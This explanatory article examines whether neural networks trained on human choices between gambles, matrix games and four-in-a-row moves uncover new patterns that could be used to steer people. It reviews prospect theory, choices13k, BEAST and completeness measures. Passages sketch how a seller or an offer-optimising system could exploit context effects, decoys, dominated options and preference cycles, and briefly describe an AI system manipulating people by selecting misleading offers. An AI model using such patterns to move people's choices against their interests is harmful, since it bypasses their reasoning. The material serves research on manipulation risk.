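# Could AI Models Find New Exploitable Regularities in Human Decision-Making?

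## What would count as a new exploitable regularity?

A regularity is a repeatable link between a person's situation and what the person chooses. For example, people tend to refuse a 50-50 bet unless the possible gain is about twice the possible loss, and they often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A regularity is exploitable if another party can use it to move people's choices towards its own goal at their expense. Shops, casinos and swindlers found many such regularities by trial and error, and psychologists and economists have catalogued many more since the 1950s.

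Machine learning offers another way to look for such regularities. Neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit data, now predict some kinds of human choice better than established theories do. These include choices between pairs of lotteries and moves in several kinds of games, according to Liang (2025) in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. If a network predicts choices it wasn't trained on better than a theory given the same information, it has picked up some pattern that the theory lacks. But it may not be possible to use that pattern to steer people, and good salespeople may already know it.

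### Choice problems and theories of choice

Much of this research uses choice problems, in which a person picks one of two options, each a list of payoffs with their probabilities. One example is a choice between a 50% chance of 100 (otherwise nothing) and 45 for sure. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the questions they put to students and faculty with this problem at ten times the stakes, 1,000 or 450 Israeli pounds. The median Israeli family then had a net income of about 3,000 pounds a month.

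The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here the gamble has an expected value of 50 and the sure sum 45, so anyone who cared only about average winnings would choose the gamble.

Under expected utility theory, people weight the subjective value, or utility, of each outcome, rather than its amount in money, by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If utility rises more slowly as sums grow, the second 50 adds less than the first, and a person can sensibly take the 45. The theory leaves the shape of the utility curve open but requires that probabilities enter the sum undistorted.

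Prospect theory drops that requirement. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, they feel losses more than equal gains, and they replace probabilities with decision weights that are too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for moderate and likely ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the parameters that many later papers treat as standard, from the choices of 25 graduate students. For a gain x, the value is x^0.88. For a loss, the same formula applies to its size, and the result counts 2.25 times as heavily. The weight that people give to a probability p of a gain is

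w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

which turns 0.5 into about 0.42. The gamble then scores 0.42 × 100^0.88, or about 24.2, and the sure sum 45^0.88, or about 28.5.

| Rule | 50% chance of 100 | 45 for sure | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 45 | gamble |
| Expected utility, utility = square root of money | 5.0 | 6.7 | sure sum |
| Expected utility, utility = money^0.88 | 28.8 | 28.5 | gamble, barely |
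| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 24.2 | 28.5 | sure sum |

The two rows with the exponent 0.88 differ only in how they treat the probability, so in this problem prospect theory gives the sure sum a higher score because it distorts the probability. Its score for the gamble equals that of a sure payment of about 37. The median student in the 1992 experiment valued the gamble at 36.

### Fitting a network to choices

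A theorist writes down a formula like these and estimates two to four numbers in it, while a neural network starts with hardly any formula. The payoffs and probabilities pass through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The last layer outputs the predicted probability that a person will pick, say, option B. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first predictions are bad. Training measures the error between each prediction and what people did, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over thousands of choices.

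*A very quick primer on risky choice and prospect theory*, a set of teaching slides, includes an example of the choice rates the network has to predict. Option A pays 8 with probability 0.95 and 37 otherwise. Option B loses 31 with probability 0.75 and otherwise wins about 87. The expected values are 9.45 and −1.5, but people chose B 22% of the time. A rule that always predicts the option with the higher expected value would predict 0%, a squared error of 0.048. A network that predicts 30% has a squared error of 0.006.

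But low error on the training data is little evidence that a network will predict new choices well. As Liang notes, a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer has enough units. It can therefore memorise the answers to the training problems, including flukes, and fail on the next problem, which researchers call overfitting. To guard against this, they keep part of the data out of training and test the network only on that part, often rotating the parts so that each serves once as the test. The choices held back can be further answers to problems in the training data, or answers to problems the network has not seen. Only the second kind of test is much use to someone who wants to design an offer nobody has made before.

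### The noise ceiling and completeness

No model can predict people's choices perfectly, because people don't always choose the same way when given the same options again. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had 155 people choose between the same 47 pairs of gambles four times. Any two answers by the same person to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time, compared with 89.8% in an earlier study that used a larger version of the same gamble set. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach given this inconsistency. As a rough estimate, if each answer is an independent draw with fixed odds, 80.7% agreement means that people pick their own favourite option at most about 89% of the time, so a model that knew everyone's favourite in every pair would still get about one choice in nine wrong.

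The limit on predictive accuracy depends on the problem and on what is being predicted. In choices between payoffs at different dates, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found inconsistent answers in around 5% of the easiest comparisons and four times that rate in the hardest. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people reversed between 20 and 30% of their choices when asked again, and close to half on some tasks. Much of this inconsistency cancels out in a large group, so the share of a crowd that picks an option is easier to predict than any one member's choice. A business that deals with crowds may only need to predict that share.

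A raw error score therefore means little until one knows the lowest error anyone could achieve. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. The completeness of a theory is the share of the predictable variation that it captures:

completeness = (baseline error − theory error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

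In an invented example, a naive baseline has an error of 40, a theory has an error of 25, and the best possible predictor has an error of 20. The theory is (40 − 25) / (40 − 20) = 75% complete. If a neural network reduces the error to 21, it is 95% complete, and its 4-point improvement over the theory comes from patterns that the theory missed. No predictor can get below 20 without new measurements of the people or the problems.

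In Fudenberg and colleagues' real example, 179 students in Zurich stated the sure amount they considered as good as each of 50 two-outcome lotteries. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts the average answer in the training data for each lottery. The mean squared error was 103.81 for expected value (the baseline), 99.67 for expected utility theory, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table. Expected utility theory is therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%. Although prospect theory's error is well above zero, a network could reduce it only slightly on these lotteries.

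The same researchers asked people to write down sequences of coin flips that would pass for random. The best theory they tested was only 24% complete on this task, so people's departures from randomness contain a lot of structure that the theory does not describe. Completeness depends on the theory, the dataset and the list of inputs, so a high score on simple lotteries does not guarantee a high score on other lotteries.

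A model can also score high because it is flexible enough to fit many different patterns. Liang reports a companion measure, restrictiveness, which runs from 0 for a model that can fit any random pattern to 1 for a model that fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so its good fit there is weak evidence that it describes how people choose. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar penalty into completeness itself by scoring a theory on the whole range of predictions it allows, not only the best-fitting one. Flexibility matters more for defending prospect theory than for finding patterns it missed, because there is little left to find in those 50 lotteries, whatever the reason for the fit. New patterns are more likely to appear in more complex problems, or in inputs the theory leaves out,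 such as wording, order or a person's recent history.

### Six conditions

When a network closes a completeness gap, what it has found counts as a new exploitable regularity only if it meets six conditions.

1. It predicts choices that played no part in finding it, and predicts them better than existing theories do from the same inputs. Otherwise it may be a fluke of the training data, or prospect theory over again.

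2. It is causal: changing the input changes the choice. Liang describes a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan in which an algorithm predicted judges' pre-trial detention decisions from defendants' mugshots. By morphing the faces, the researchers worked out that well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants were likelier to go free. The morphs isolate what moves the algorithm's prediction. Whether a haircut would move a judge is something only an experiment on judges could settle.

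3. The influencer controls the input. A defendant can get a haircut before the hearing but can't do much about the shape of a face. A seller controls the order, wording and timing of offers and has no say over the buyer's age, however well age predicts purchases.

4. It works against the chooser's interests. This is the hardest condition to check. Someone who values the 50% chance of 100 at 37 will gladly sell it for 38, and a buyer who collects many such gambles makes 12 on each, on average. But insurers live off the same taste for certainty, and plenty of their customers are right to want the policy, so the other side's profit does not establish harm. Better evidence would be that people accept something worse in every respect than an alternative in front of them, or that they want to undo the choice once they learn how the seller arranged it.

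5. No known bias or sales practice already covers it. The list of known ones is long. Tversky and Kahneman opened their 1992 paper with five established departures from the standard theory, among them framing effects and loss aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday tactics that mostly have names already, from the guilt trip to gaslighting. Machines rediscover things too. Liang describes an automated search for violations of expected utility theory that turned up the Allais paradox, which dates from 1953: people care more about the step from a 99% chance to certainty than about the step from 10% to 11%. The search also produced anomalies that nobody had documented, and only those could count as new.

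6. It holds outside the task in which researchers found it.

The sixth condition may be hard to meet, because even the best-known regularities vary in strength from one setting to another. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers. On average, the estimates fit the familiar pattern, in which people respond too weakly to changes in probability and value each extra unit of money less than the one before. But the sizes of these effects varied widely between studies, and the best single predictor of the estimates was the method experimenters used to elicit choices, which should make no difference under the theory. Even after controlling for many study features, Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in the probability-weighting parameters.

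Flexible models seem to generalise to new domains less well than theories do. In work by Andrews and colleagues that Liang summarises, black-box algorithms predicted better than economic models of risk preference when the training and test data came from the same domain, but worse across domains, particularly when the new data involved different lotteries. People also change how they choose. Over four rounds, the participants in Spicer and colleagues' experiment became more consistent and moved towards simple rules of thumb, but got no closer to maximising expected value. A pattern fitted to someone's first fifty choices may therefore no longer hold by the two-hundredth.

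These conditions need different kinds of evidence. Held-out data can show that a regularity predicts people's decisions. An experiment in which a program chooses what people encounter, and tries to push them towards a target, can show that the regularity is causal and that the program can use it to control decisions in the laboratory. Showing that a program can steer people in ordinary life requires evidence from ordinary life, where they can walk away, ask a friend, or not pay attention.

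### Using a pattern without understanding it

A regularity can count even if no one can explain it, because people can exploit it without knowing why it works. Given a model that predicts choices well, a program can generate a thousand versions of an offer, run each through the model, and send the one with the highest predicted chance of being accepted.

Theoretical results also give some reason to expect that accurate prediction will be easier to achieve than explanation. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) points to problems where finding an accurate predictor is computationally easy, but finding one of a given readable form is probably intractable. For example, suppose people accept a car if it has enough of the features they care about, such as being electric, white or cheap. Recovering the exact list of features, each simply in or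 out, is hard in the worst case. If each feature can instead carry any fractional weight, standard methods quickly find a rule that predicts just as well, but that rule no longer shows which features are on the list. These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that human choice is among the hard cases. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a person could readily state any pattern a machine can use.

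Whoever checks whether a pattern is new has to describe it well enough to compare it with known biases and sales practices. A consumer body would also need that description, because it could hardly warn people about an effect that exists only as several million model weights.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing beliefs or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about their goals and the evidence must hold up when the listener examines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or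 understanding, and treats distinguishing it from legitimate influence as an unresolved problem.

Both halves of the definition, deceiving and bypassing, are needed. A candidate with no religious belief might fill speeches with scripture so that devout voters will think the candidate is one of them. If they vote for the candidate because they trust people who share their faith, their reasoning has not been bypassed, but it rests on a false premise that the candidate supplied. Emotional appeals are harder to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence through cues other than the merits of an argument, yet a frightening warning about a real danger may be both emotional and fair.

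Manipulation and the exploitation of a regularity overlap, but they are not the same thing. A program that reorders the options on a screen, or times the rewards in a game, can exploit a regularity without communicating any claim. This is not persuasion if persuasion requires communication, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses "persuasion" more widely, for any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Under either definition, the program may well bypass people's reasoning. A chatbot that lies about a product's safety record also manipulates its user, but by a long-known method. Manipulation in this sense does not require a manipulator who understands it. If a system picks the offer with the highest predicted chance of acceptance, and people accept it because it misleads them, the offer is manipulative even if no person chose to mislead anyone.

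## What did neural networks find in people's choices between gambles?

A network found almost no patterns in people's choices between the fifty simple lotteries from Zurich that prospect theory did not already account for. Finding new patterns required far more choice problems, and more varied ones. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected them in what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They trained networks on people's choices in 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset.

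The most flexible network predicted choices better than prospect theory did. Most of its advantage came from capturing context dependence, which means that the value a person gives one gamble changes with the other gamble on offer.

### The dataset

The problems come from choices13k, a larger collection of more than 240,000 judgments on some 13,000 problems, which Bourgin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. According to Thomas and colleagues (2024), who reanalysed it in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant worked through 20 problems, choosing several times in each, and received $0.75 plus a bonus that depended on one randomly drawn choice. Peterson and colleagues kept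 only problems that stated every probability, and only trials in which people had feedback on the outcomes.

Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on about 9,000 problems to predict the share of people who chose gamble A. They tested the networks on the remaining 1,000 or so problems and averaged the results over 50 runs. They mainly measured mean squared error, but also counted the problems in which a model correctly predicted the majority choice. This count is easier to understand but coarse, since a 51–49 split counts as much as a 95–5 one.

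The dataset has about 18 judgments per problem. If the whole population would split 55 to 45, the less popular option would still win a majority in a random sample of 18 about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect model would therefore score well below 100% at predicting the majority choice, so a gain of two or three points is a larger share of the possible improvement than it seems.

### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

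Peterson and colleagues took the equations of existing theories and let small neural networks learn the curves inside them. They call the results differentiable decision theories because training can improve them by small adjustments, as it does any neural network. They then built a series of these models, each with fewer assumptions than the one before. If dropping an assumption lowers the error on new problems, people's choices probably violate that assumption.

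Suppose gamble A pays amounts xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and V(A) is the value a person puts on it. All but the last class of models turn values into choices in the same way:

P(A) = exp(ηV(A)) / (exp(ηV(A)) + exp(ηV(B)))

When η is near zero, people choose almost at random. When it is large, they nearly always take the gamble they value more.

| Class of model | Formula | What training can adjust |
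|---|---|---|
| Expected value | V(A) = Σ xᵢpᵢ | only η |
| Learned expected utility | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)pᵢ | the utility curve u |
| Learned prospect theory | V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ)π(pᵢ) | u and the probability weights π |
| Value-based | V(A) = f(x_A, p_A) | any score that depends on A alone |
| Context-dependent | P(A) = g(x_A, p_A, x_B, p_B) | any rule that uses both gambles |

An expected utility model with a learned utility curve predicted the majority choice in 81.41% of problems. The curve looked much like those economists had designed by hand, flattening as sums grew and differing between gains and losses. It still predicted choices better than any of the hand-designed curves, and a quarter of the data was enough to learn it.

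Learned prospect theory reached 82.33%. Its weighting curve gave too much weight to medium and low probabilities, but much less so than in most applications of the theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute the smaller distortion partly to their wider range of problems. Classic studies used a few dozen problems, and the distortion may be unusually strong in those.

Cumulative prospect theory, the modern standard version of the theory, ranks the outcomes and distorts cumulative probabilities. It predicted choices better than the 1979 version when Peterson and colleagues trained on as little data as earlier experiments had, but slightly worse when they used their full dataset. Some of its popularity may therefore be due to small datasets.

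The value-based model drops the weighted sum. It can give a gamble any score, as long as the score doesn't depend on the other gamble. This reduced the error more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did.

Letting each gamble affect the value of the other improved predictions the most. The context-dependent network, an ordinary neural network that takes in all the information about both gambles, predicted the majority choice in 84.81% of problems, about one more problem in 40 than learned prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues treat its error as an estimate of the lowest error any theory could achieve on these data. They also tested 21 published theories, some of which include context effects, and none did better than prospect theory.

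### How the researchers found out what the network had learned

A better score does not reveal which features of the other gamble matter. To narrow this down, Peterson and colleagues went back to the weighted sum and let its curves depend on chosen pieces of information:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ, c₁) π(pᵢ, c₂)

Here c₁ stands for whatever the utility may depend on, and c₂ for whatever the probability weights may depend on. Predictions barely improved when utility could depend on the other payoffs within the same gamble, but they improved markedly when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Letting the probability weights depend on the probabilities in both gambles improved them a little more. So multiplying utilities by weights and adding them up still largely works, but the utilities change with the payoffs in both gambles.

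They also compared the network with the classic theories problem by problem, an approach close to scientific regret minimisation, which uses a black box to find a theory's mistakes. The largest gaps appeared in two kinds of problem. In the first, one gamble was dominated, meaning that every one of its outcomes was worse than every outcome of the other gamble. In the second, the choice was between a gamble that would probably lose money and a highly uncertain one.

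Dominated gambles show why scoring each option separately is a mistake. Suppose that people who face a hard comparison choose the option worth 1 more only 55% of the time. A theory that predicts choices only from the difference between two scores must then also predict 55% when the choice is between 11 for sure and 10 for sure. But almost everyone who is paying attention takes the 11. The difference in value is the same in both cases, so you have to look at the two options together to see that the second choice is easier.

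Peterson and colleagues used these clues to build an interpretable model called a mixture of theories. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one with loss aversion, and two weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities as they are and one that overweights low ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. For dominated gambles, the model instead predicts a fixed choice rate learned from the data.

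A hypothetical coin flip wins 20 or loses 10. If utility equals money, so that gains and losses count equally, the flip is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, it is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −1.25. The mix of these two utility curves can change with the other gamble on offer, so the same flip can look attractive in one pairing and unattractive in another.

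The mixture model predicted the majority choice in 84.15% of problems. It had a slightly lower squared error than the unconstrained network and needed less data. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted it to individual participants, its average squared error on their other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. This reduction of about 8% is useful, but the model's predictions for individuals were still far from perfect.

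Most of what the neural networks found was already known. Diminishing utility, loss aversion and the overweighting of small probabilities had been in textbooks for decades, and it was obvious that people prefer larger payoffs. Reichman and colleagues describe the new model as a modified prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context.

The new part of the model is its rule for when each utility or weighting curve applies. The best predictors of which utility curve people used were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and how much the payoffs varied. For the weighting curves, they were the smallest payoff and the number of losses. The model did about as well when the mixing networks received only the payoffs and not the probabilities. On this account, loss aversion is less a fixed trait than a response to the payoffs on offer. But the rule is encoded in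 two small neural networks, so the model is only partly interpretable.

### Guessing in the online data

Thomas and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned about people in general or only about people on Mechanical Turk. They compared choices13k with data from two earlier prediction competitions, held in 2015 and 2018. Those data came from students at two Israeli institutions, who had made similar choices in laboratories.

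A network trained on the large dataset, choices13k, did not predict the laboratory choices well, which suggests that the dataset did not capture human choice well. A random forest, a simpler method, did better when trained on the same data. A network trained on the 2015 laboratory data had a squared error of 0.0053 on new laboratory problems and 0.0277 on new problems from choices13k. Every model tested did much better on the kind of data it was trained on.

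Dominance accounted for a good part of the difference. The share of people who chose the dominant gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, and between 62% and 97% online. More generally, the more one gamble's expected payoff exceeded the other's, the further the share of people choosing it online fell below the laboratory share. Thomas and colleagues use a wider definition of dominance, under which one gamble is at least as likely as the other to reach any given payoff. It covers 16% of the choices13k problems.

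Thomas and colleagues suspected noise in the online data and modelled it with two parameters. They assumed that 27.6% of the online participants guessed at random. For everyone else, they took the laboratory network's predicted probability p and multiplied its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose a gamble, shrinking the log-odds lowers the prediction to about 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to about 76%. This adjustment cut the laboratory network's error on the online data from 0.0269 to 0.0149, which closed more than half the gap to the networks trained on choices13k.

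So the apparently better theory of choice was partly a good description of inattentive participants. The mixture model's fixed choice rate for dominated gambles is the most obvious candidate for that part, since it must include any guessing.

But guessing does not explain everything, because it pulls every choice rate towards 50% without pushing it past that point, so it cannot turn a majority for one gamble into a majority for the other. Guessing could account for part of the improvement in squared error, but it poorly explains why the context-dependent network was 2.5 percentage points more accurate at predicting majority choices. Peterson and colleagues also repeated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 new problems, although those participants came from another online platform and may have been just as distracted.

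It is also unclear which dataset would be more useful to someone who wants to influence people. Thomas and colleagues note that laboratory participants often fail attention checks, and that Mechanical Turk workers did better on a similar check. A worker rushing through a task may also resemble an online shopper more than a paid student in a laboratory does.

### Psychologists already had a model with context

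Another challenge is that a psychological model already used context before anyone trained these networks. Its name is BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, and Erev and colleagues published it in 2017. Under BEAST, a person chooses gamble A if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, e is random noise, and ST is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists four ways of imagining them. People may imagine each outcome with its stated probability, treat all outcomes as equally likely, look only at whether they would win or lose, or expect the worst. In the calibration the paper uses, nobody imagines more than three outcomes.

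Relying on such small samples makes people vulnerable to offers with rare, large costs. Suppose a contract saves a customer $1 in 95% of months and costs them $40 in the others. The customer loses about $1 a month on average, but 86% of three-month samples contain no bad month. A customer who relies mostly on one of those samples will like the contract.

BEAST also differs from prospect theory in how people treat the description of a gamble. In prospect theory, they believe the stated odds and value each option separately. In BEAST, as Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, people doubt the description and behave as if they were recalling similar situations and repeating what worked best in them.

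*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports an open competition between the rival approaches. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. The winning hybrid fed BEAST's predictions and 13 features based on BEAST's psychological ideas into gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Four of its five developers later wrote the 2021 paper with another colleague.

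Each model's score was the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7 and the entry without theory 15.2. A purely psychological model built largely on BEAST came second with 22.7, not significantly worse than the winner. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with those of BEAST, so machine learning had made only small corrections.

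Theory still helped when models had thousands of problems to learn from instead of 210. Peterson and colleagues did find that BEAST on its own predicted best with little data and fell behind their network as the data grew. But when Plonsky and colleagues tested their hybrid, by then named BEAST-GB, on choices13k in a later version of their paper, it predicted better than purely data-driven networks. Bourgin and colleagues had already found a similar result by pretraining a network on artificial choices generated by BEAST before showing it human ones, which reduced its errors even on their full dataset.

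The hybrid's success makes it harder to call context dependence a discovery of the networks. *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), a short comment on the work of Peterson and colleagues, concludes more modestly that the key problem with popular theories is that they value each option in isolation. The results of two competitions with laboratory participants had already counted against such theories. The networks and the larger dataset added a measurement of how much accuracy theories lose by valuing options in isolation, and of which parts of the context matter most.

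### Short formulas

A program can also search for formulas directly, a method called symbolic regression. It builds formulas by combining payoffs, probabilities and constants with operations such as multiplication and powers. It keeps those with the best trade-off between accuracy and length, then alters and recombines them over many rounds. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) also gave the best formulas so far, and the problems they predicted worst, to a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which proposed improvements.

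As a check on the method, they ran it on choices13k. Length here is the number of symbols in the formula.

| What the formula amounts to | Length | Majority choice predicted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 | 50.4% | 0.0488 |
| Nearly expected value | 10 | 77.2% | 0.0256 |
| Expected utility | 14 | 81.3% | 0.0221 |
| Prospect theory | 30 | 82.4% | 0.0200 |
| Prospect theory with an asymmetric comparison | 38 | 81.1% | 0.0190 |

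Hong and colleagues point out that their version of prospect theory is more accurate (82.4%) than the learned version of Peterson and colleagues (82.33%). The difference is less than one problem in a thousand, so the two are about equally accurate. The more interesting result is that one line of algebra does as well as a prospect theory whose curves came from neural networks.

It is less clear whether the program rediscovered prospect theory. Its formula weights probabilities by exp(−a(−ln p)^b), a form that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 1998. The prompt told the language model that it was an expert in behavioural decision models. Prelec's formula was almost certainly in the model's training data, so the model may simply have reproduced it from there.

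The longest formula in the table comes closer to a new idea. It compares the gambles using different constants depending on which one is ahead, so an advantage for A need not count as much as an equal advantage for B. This lowers the squared error by 5%, but the formula correctly predicts the majority's choice less often. None of these formulas reaches the mixture model's 84%, and the gap is roughly the part of context dependence that nobody has yet expressed in a one-line formula.

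### What a seller could do with context dependence

Context dependence meets the first three conditions for an exploitable regularity fairly well. The networks predicted choices in new problems, at least among similar participants. Peterson and colleagues set the payoffs and probabilities, so changes in the gambles probably caused the changes in choices. Sellers also decide which options appear next to each other.

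If people valued each option in isolation, a seller could use a second option to promote the first only by making the second less attractive. But when an option's value depends on what it is compared with, some rivals raise the value of the seller's preferred option and others lower it, even if people would find those rivals equally attractive on their own. A seller could use a network like the one Peterson and colleagues trained to find the rivals that raise it most.

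Sellers have long done something similar with decoys, which are options added mainly to make another option look better. Suppose a hotel offers a room for 100, or a room with breakfast for 130. It then adds a non-cancellable version of the second option at the same price. Hardly anyone should pick this third option, but because it is plainly worse than the second and not plainly worse than the first, it can push guests towards the second. Marketing researchers have studied this effect since the early 1980s. Shops use another kind of context effect when they place an expensive model beside the one they hope to sell.

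Peterson and colleagues' network cannot have learned the decoy effect, because their participants never saw more than two gambles at once. It learned how one gamble changes the appeal of the other. Salespeople already use similar comparisons, so the general idea is not new. A new technique would have to use a specific kind of pairing that works well and that no marketer would have thought of. Peterson and colleagues describe which payoffs matter, but they do not report such a pairing.

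Harm is easiest to show for dominated gambles. If 27.6% of customers guess, about 14 in 100 will pick the worse of two options for that reason alone, and a seller can profit by offering a bad deal alongside a better one. Sellers have long used pre-ticked boxes and overpriced extras to profit from customers who don't read carefully.

Preference cycles, which context-dependent models allow, might offer a subtler way to exploit people. A person might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In an old thought experiment called the money pump, a trader charges such a person a small fee for each swap until they hold their original gamble again and have lost the fees. Someone with a good network could search for three gambles that form such a cycle. But a model that allows cycles does not necessarily contain strong ones, and the victim would have to pay for several swaps without noticing that they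 were returning to the gamble they started with.

The condition with the weakest support is that the pattern holds outside the original task. Participants had to pick one of two gambles, whereas a shopper can leave without buying. The sums were small, and Thomas and colleagues question whether the models would work for larger sums or more options. Real offers also seldom list payoffs and probabilities in a table. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) addresses part of this problem by modelling choices between gambles described in words. Some of its models were pretrained on 20,000 numerical problems that BEAST had labelled.

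Hong and colleagues' main experiment shows how much presentation can matter. They asked 2,640 people to play a supplier who sends a promotion to one of two customers. Everyone saw each customer's chance of buying with and without the promotion, and about half also saw the resulting probabilities of zero, one or two sales. When the promotion raised both customers' chances equally, people tended to favour the customer who was already more likely to buy. This preference was clearly weaker among those who saw the extra probabilities, although the options were the same and the extra information did not increase their sales.

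A network trained on only one of these displays could therefore misjudge how people respond to the other. To test whether context dependence gives a seller anything new, researchers would need to have a network and an experienced marketer each design a menu from the same products, then compare how many real customers choose the target product from each menu. Peterson and colleagues measured choices between gambles and did not try to steer people towards either one.

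## What did they find in games, planning and learning from reward?

Most decisions are harder than choosing between two gambles with stated odds and no opponent. The result of a negotiation depends on what the other side does, a good move in a board game depends on the moves that may follow, and someone trying out restaurants has to learn the odds from experience. Researchers have trained networks on large records of all these kinds of decision. The networks again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, although some of the flaws they exposed were in the theories rather than in people's decision-making.

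### Matrix games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games, 17 times as many games as the largest earlier collection. Each of 4,673 US participants played 20 games for small sums, each time against a new anonymous opponent, and learned no results until the end. The data therefore show how people play a game the first time they see it.

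In each game, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, without knowing the other's choice. Here is an invented example, with your points first in each cell:

| | Other picks C | Other picks D |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 40, 10 | 10, 20 |
| You pick B | 20, 10 | 20, 30 |

If you assume the other player is equally likely to pick C or D, A earns you 25 points on average and B earns 20, so you pick A. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. But D gives the other player more points than C whether you pick A or B. A level-2 player expects the other player to notice this and choose D, so they pick B, which earns 20 points against D, while A earns 10. B and D are a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

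Zhu and colleagues scored theories by completeness, a scale on which random guessing gets 0% and a neural network given only the payoffs gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. By squared error, it did worse than assuming that everyone chooses at random, presumably because it tends to predict that everyone will make the same choice, and people seldom do. A model of level-1 players who dislike risk and make some mistakes scored 82%, and the best model with the same settings in every game scored 86.5%.

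To find out what was missing, the researchers let small networks adjust those settings to each game. The most important was η, which plays the same part here as in the models of gambles. Suppose you are sure the other player will pick D, so B is worth 10 points more to you than A. If η is 0.3, you pick B 95% of the time. If η is 0.05, you pick it only 62% of the time, with the same beliefs and stakes.

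With everyone fixed at level 2, letting η vary from game to game raised completeness from 86% to 94%. Letting people's beliefs about their opponents' mistakes vary as well raised it to 96%, and letting the depth of reasoning vary added only one more point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that both people's ability to respond well and their capacity to reason about others depend on the game, though most of the gain came from letting the ability to respond well vary. People seem to think a similar number of steps ahead across games, but they are much worse at acting on their reasoning in some games than in others.

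They were less reliable when payoffs varied widely, when the two players' top payoffs were far apart, when reaching the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning, and when the better row depended on the column, as in the example above. They were more reliable when one cell was best for both players and neither could gain by leaving it. Changing the bottom-right cell from 20, 30 to 50, 30 would give the example such a cell.

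In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in the games that these features marked as complex, though the correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24). The features explain only a third of the variation in η, so most of what the network learned about which games are hard remains unexplained. Part of the unexplained variation may have little to do with strategy. If people judge differences proportionally, a 10-point difference looks small next to 45 points and large next to 12, and a formula that uses raw points will count the resulting choices as extra mistakes.

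### Planning in four-in-a-row

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) used far more data in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, with 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million users of the mobile app Peak. The users played four-in-a-row against a program on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The first player to line up four pieces in any direction wins.

The baseline theory was a model that searches ahead as a person might. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. It simulates the most promising moves and the replies to them, and drops lines of play that score badly. It also ignores some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. Earlier work had tested and tuned this model extensively.

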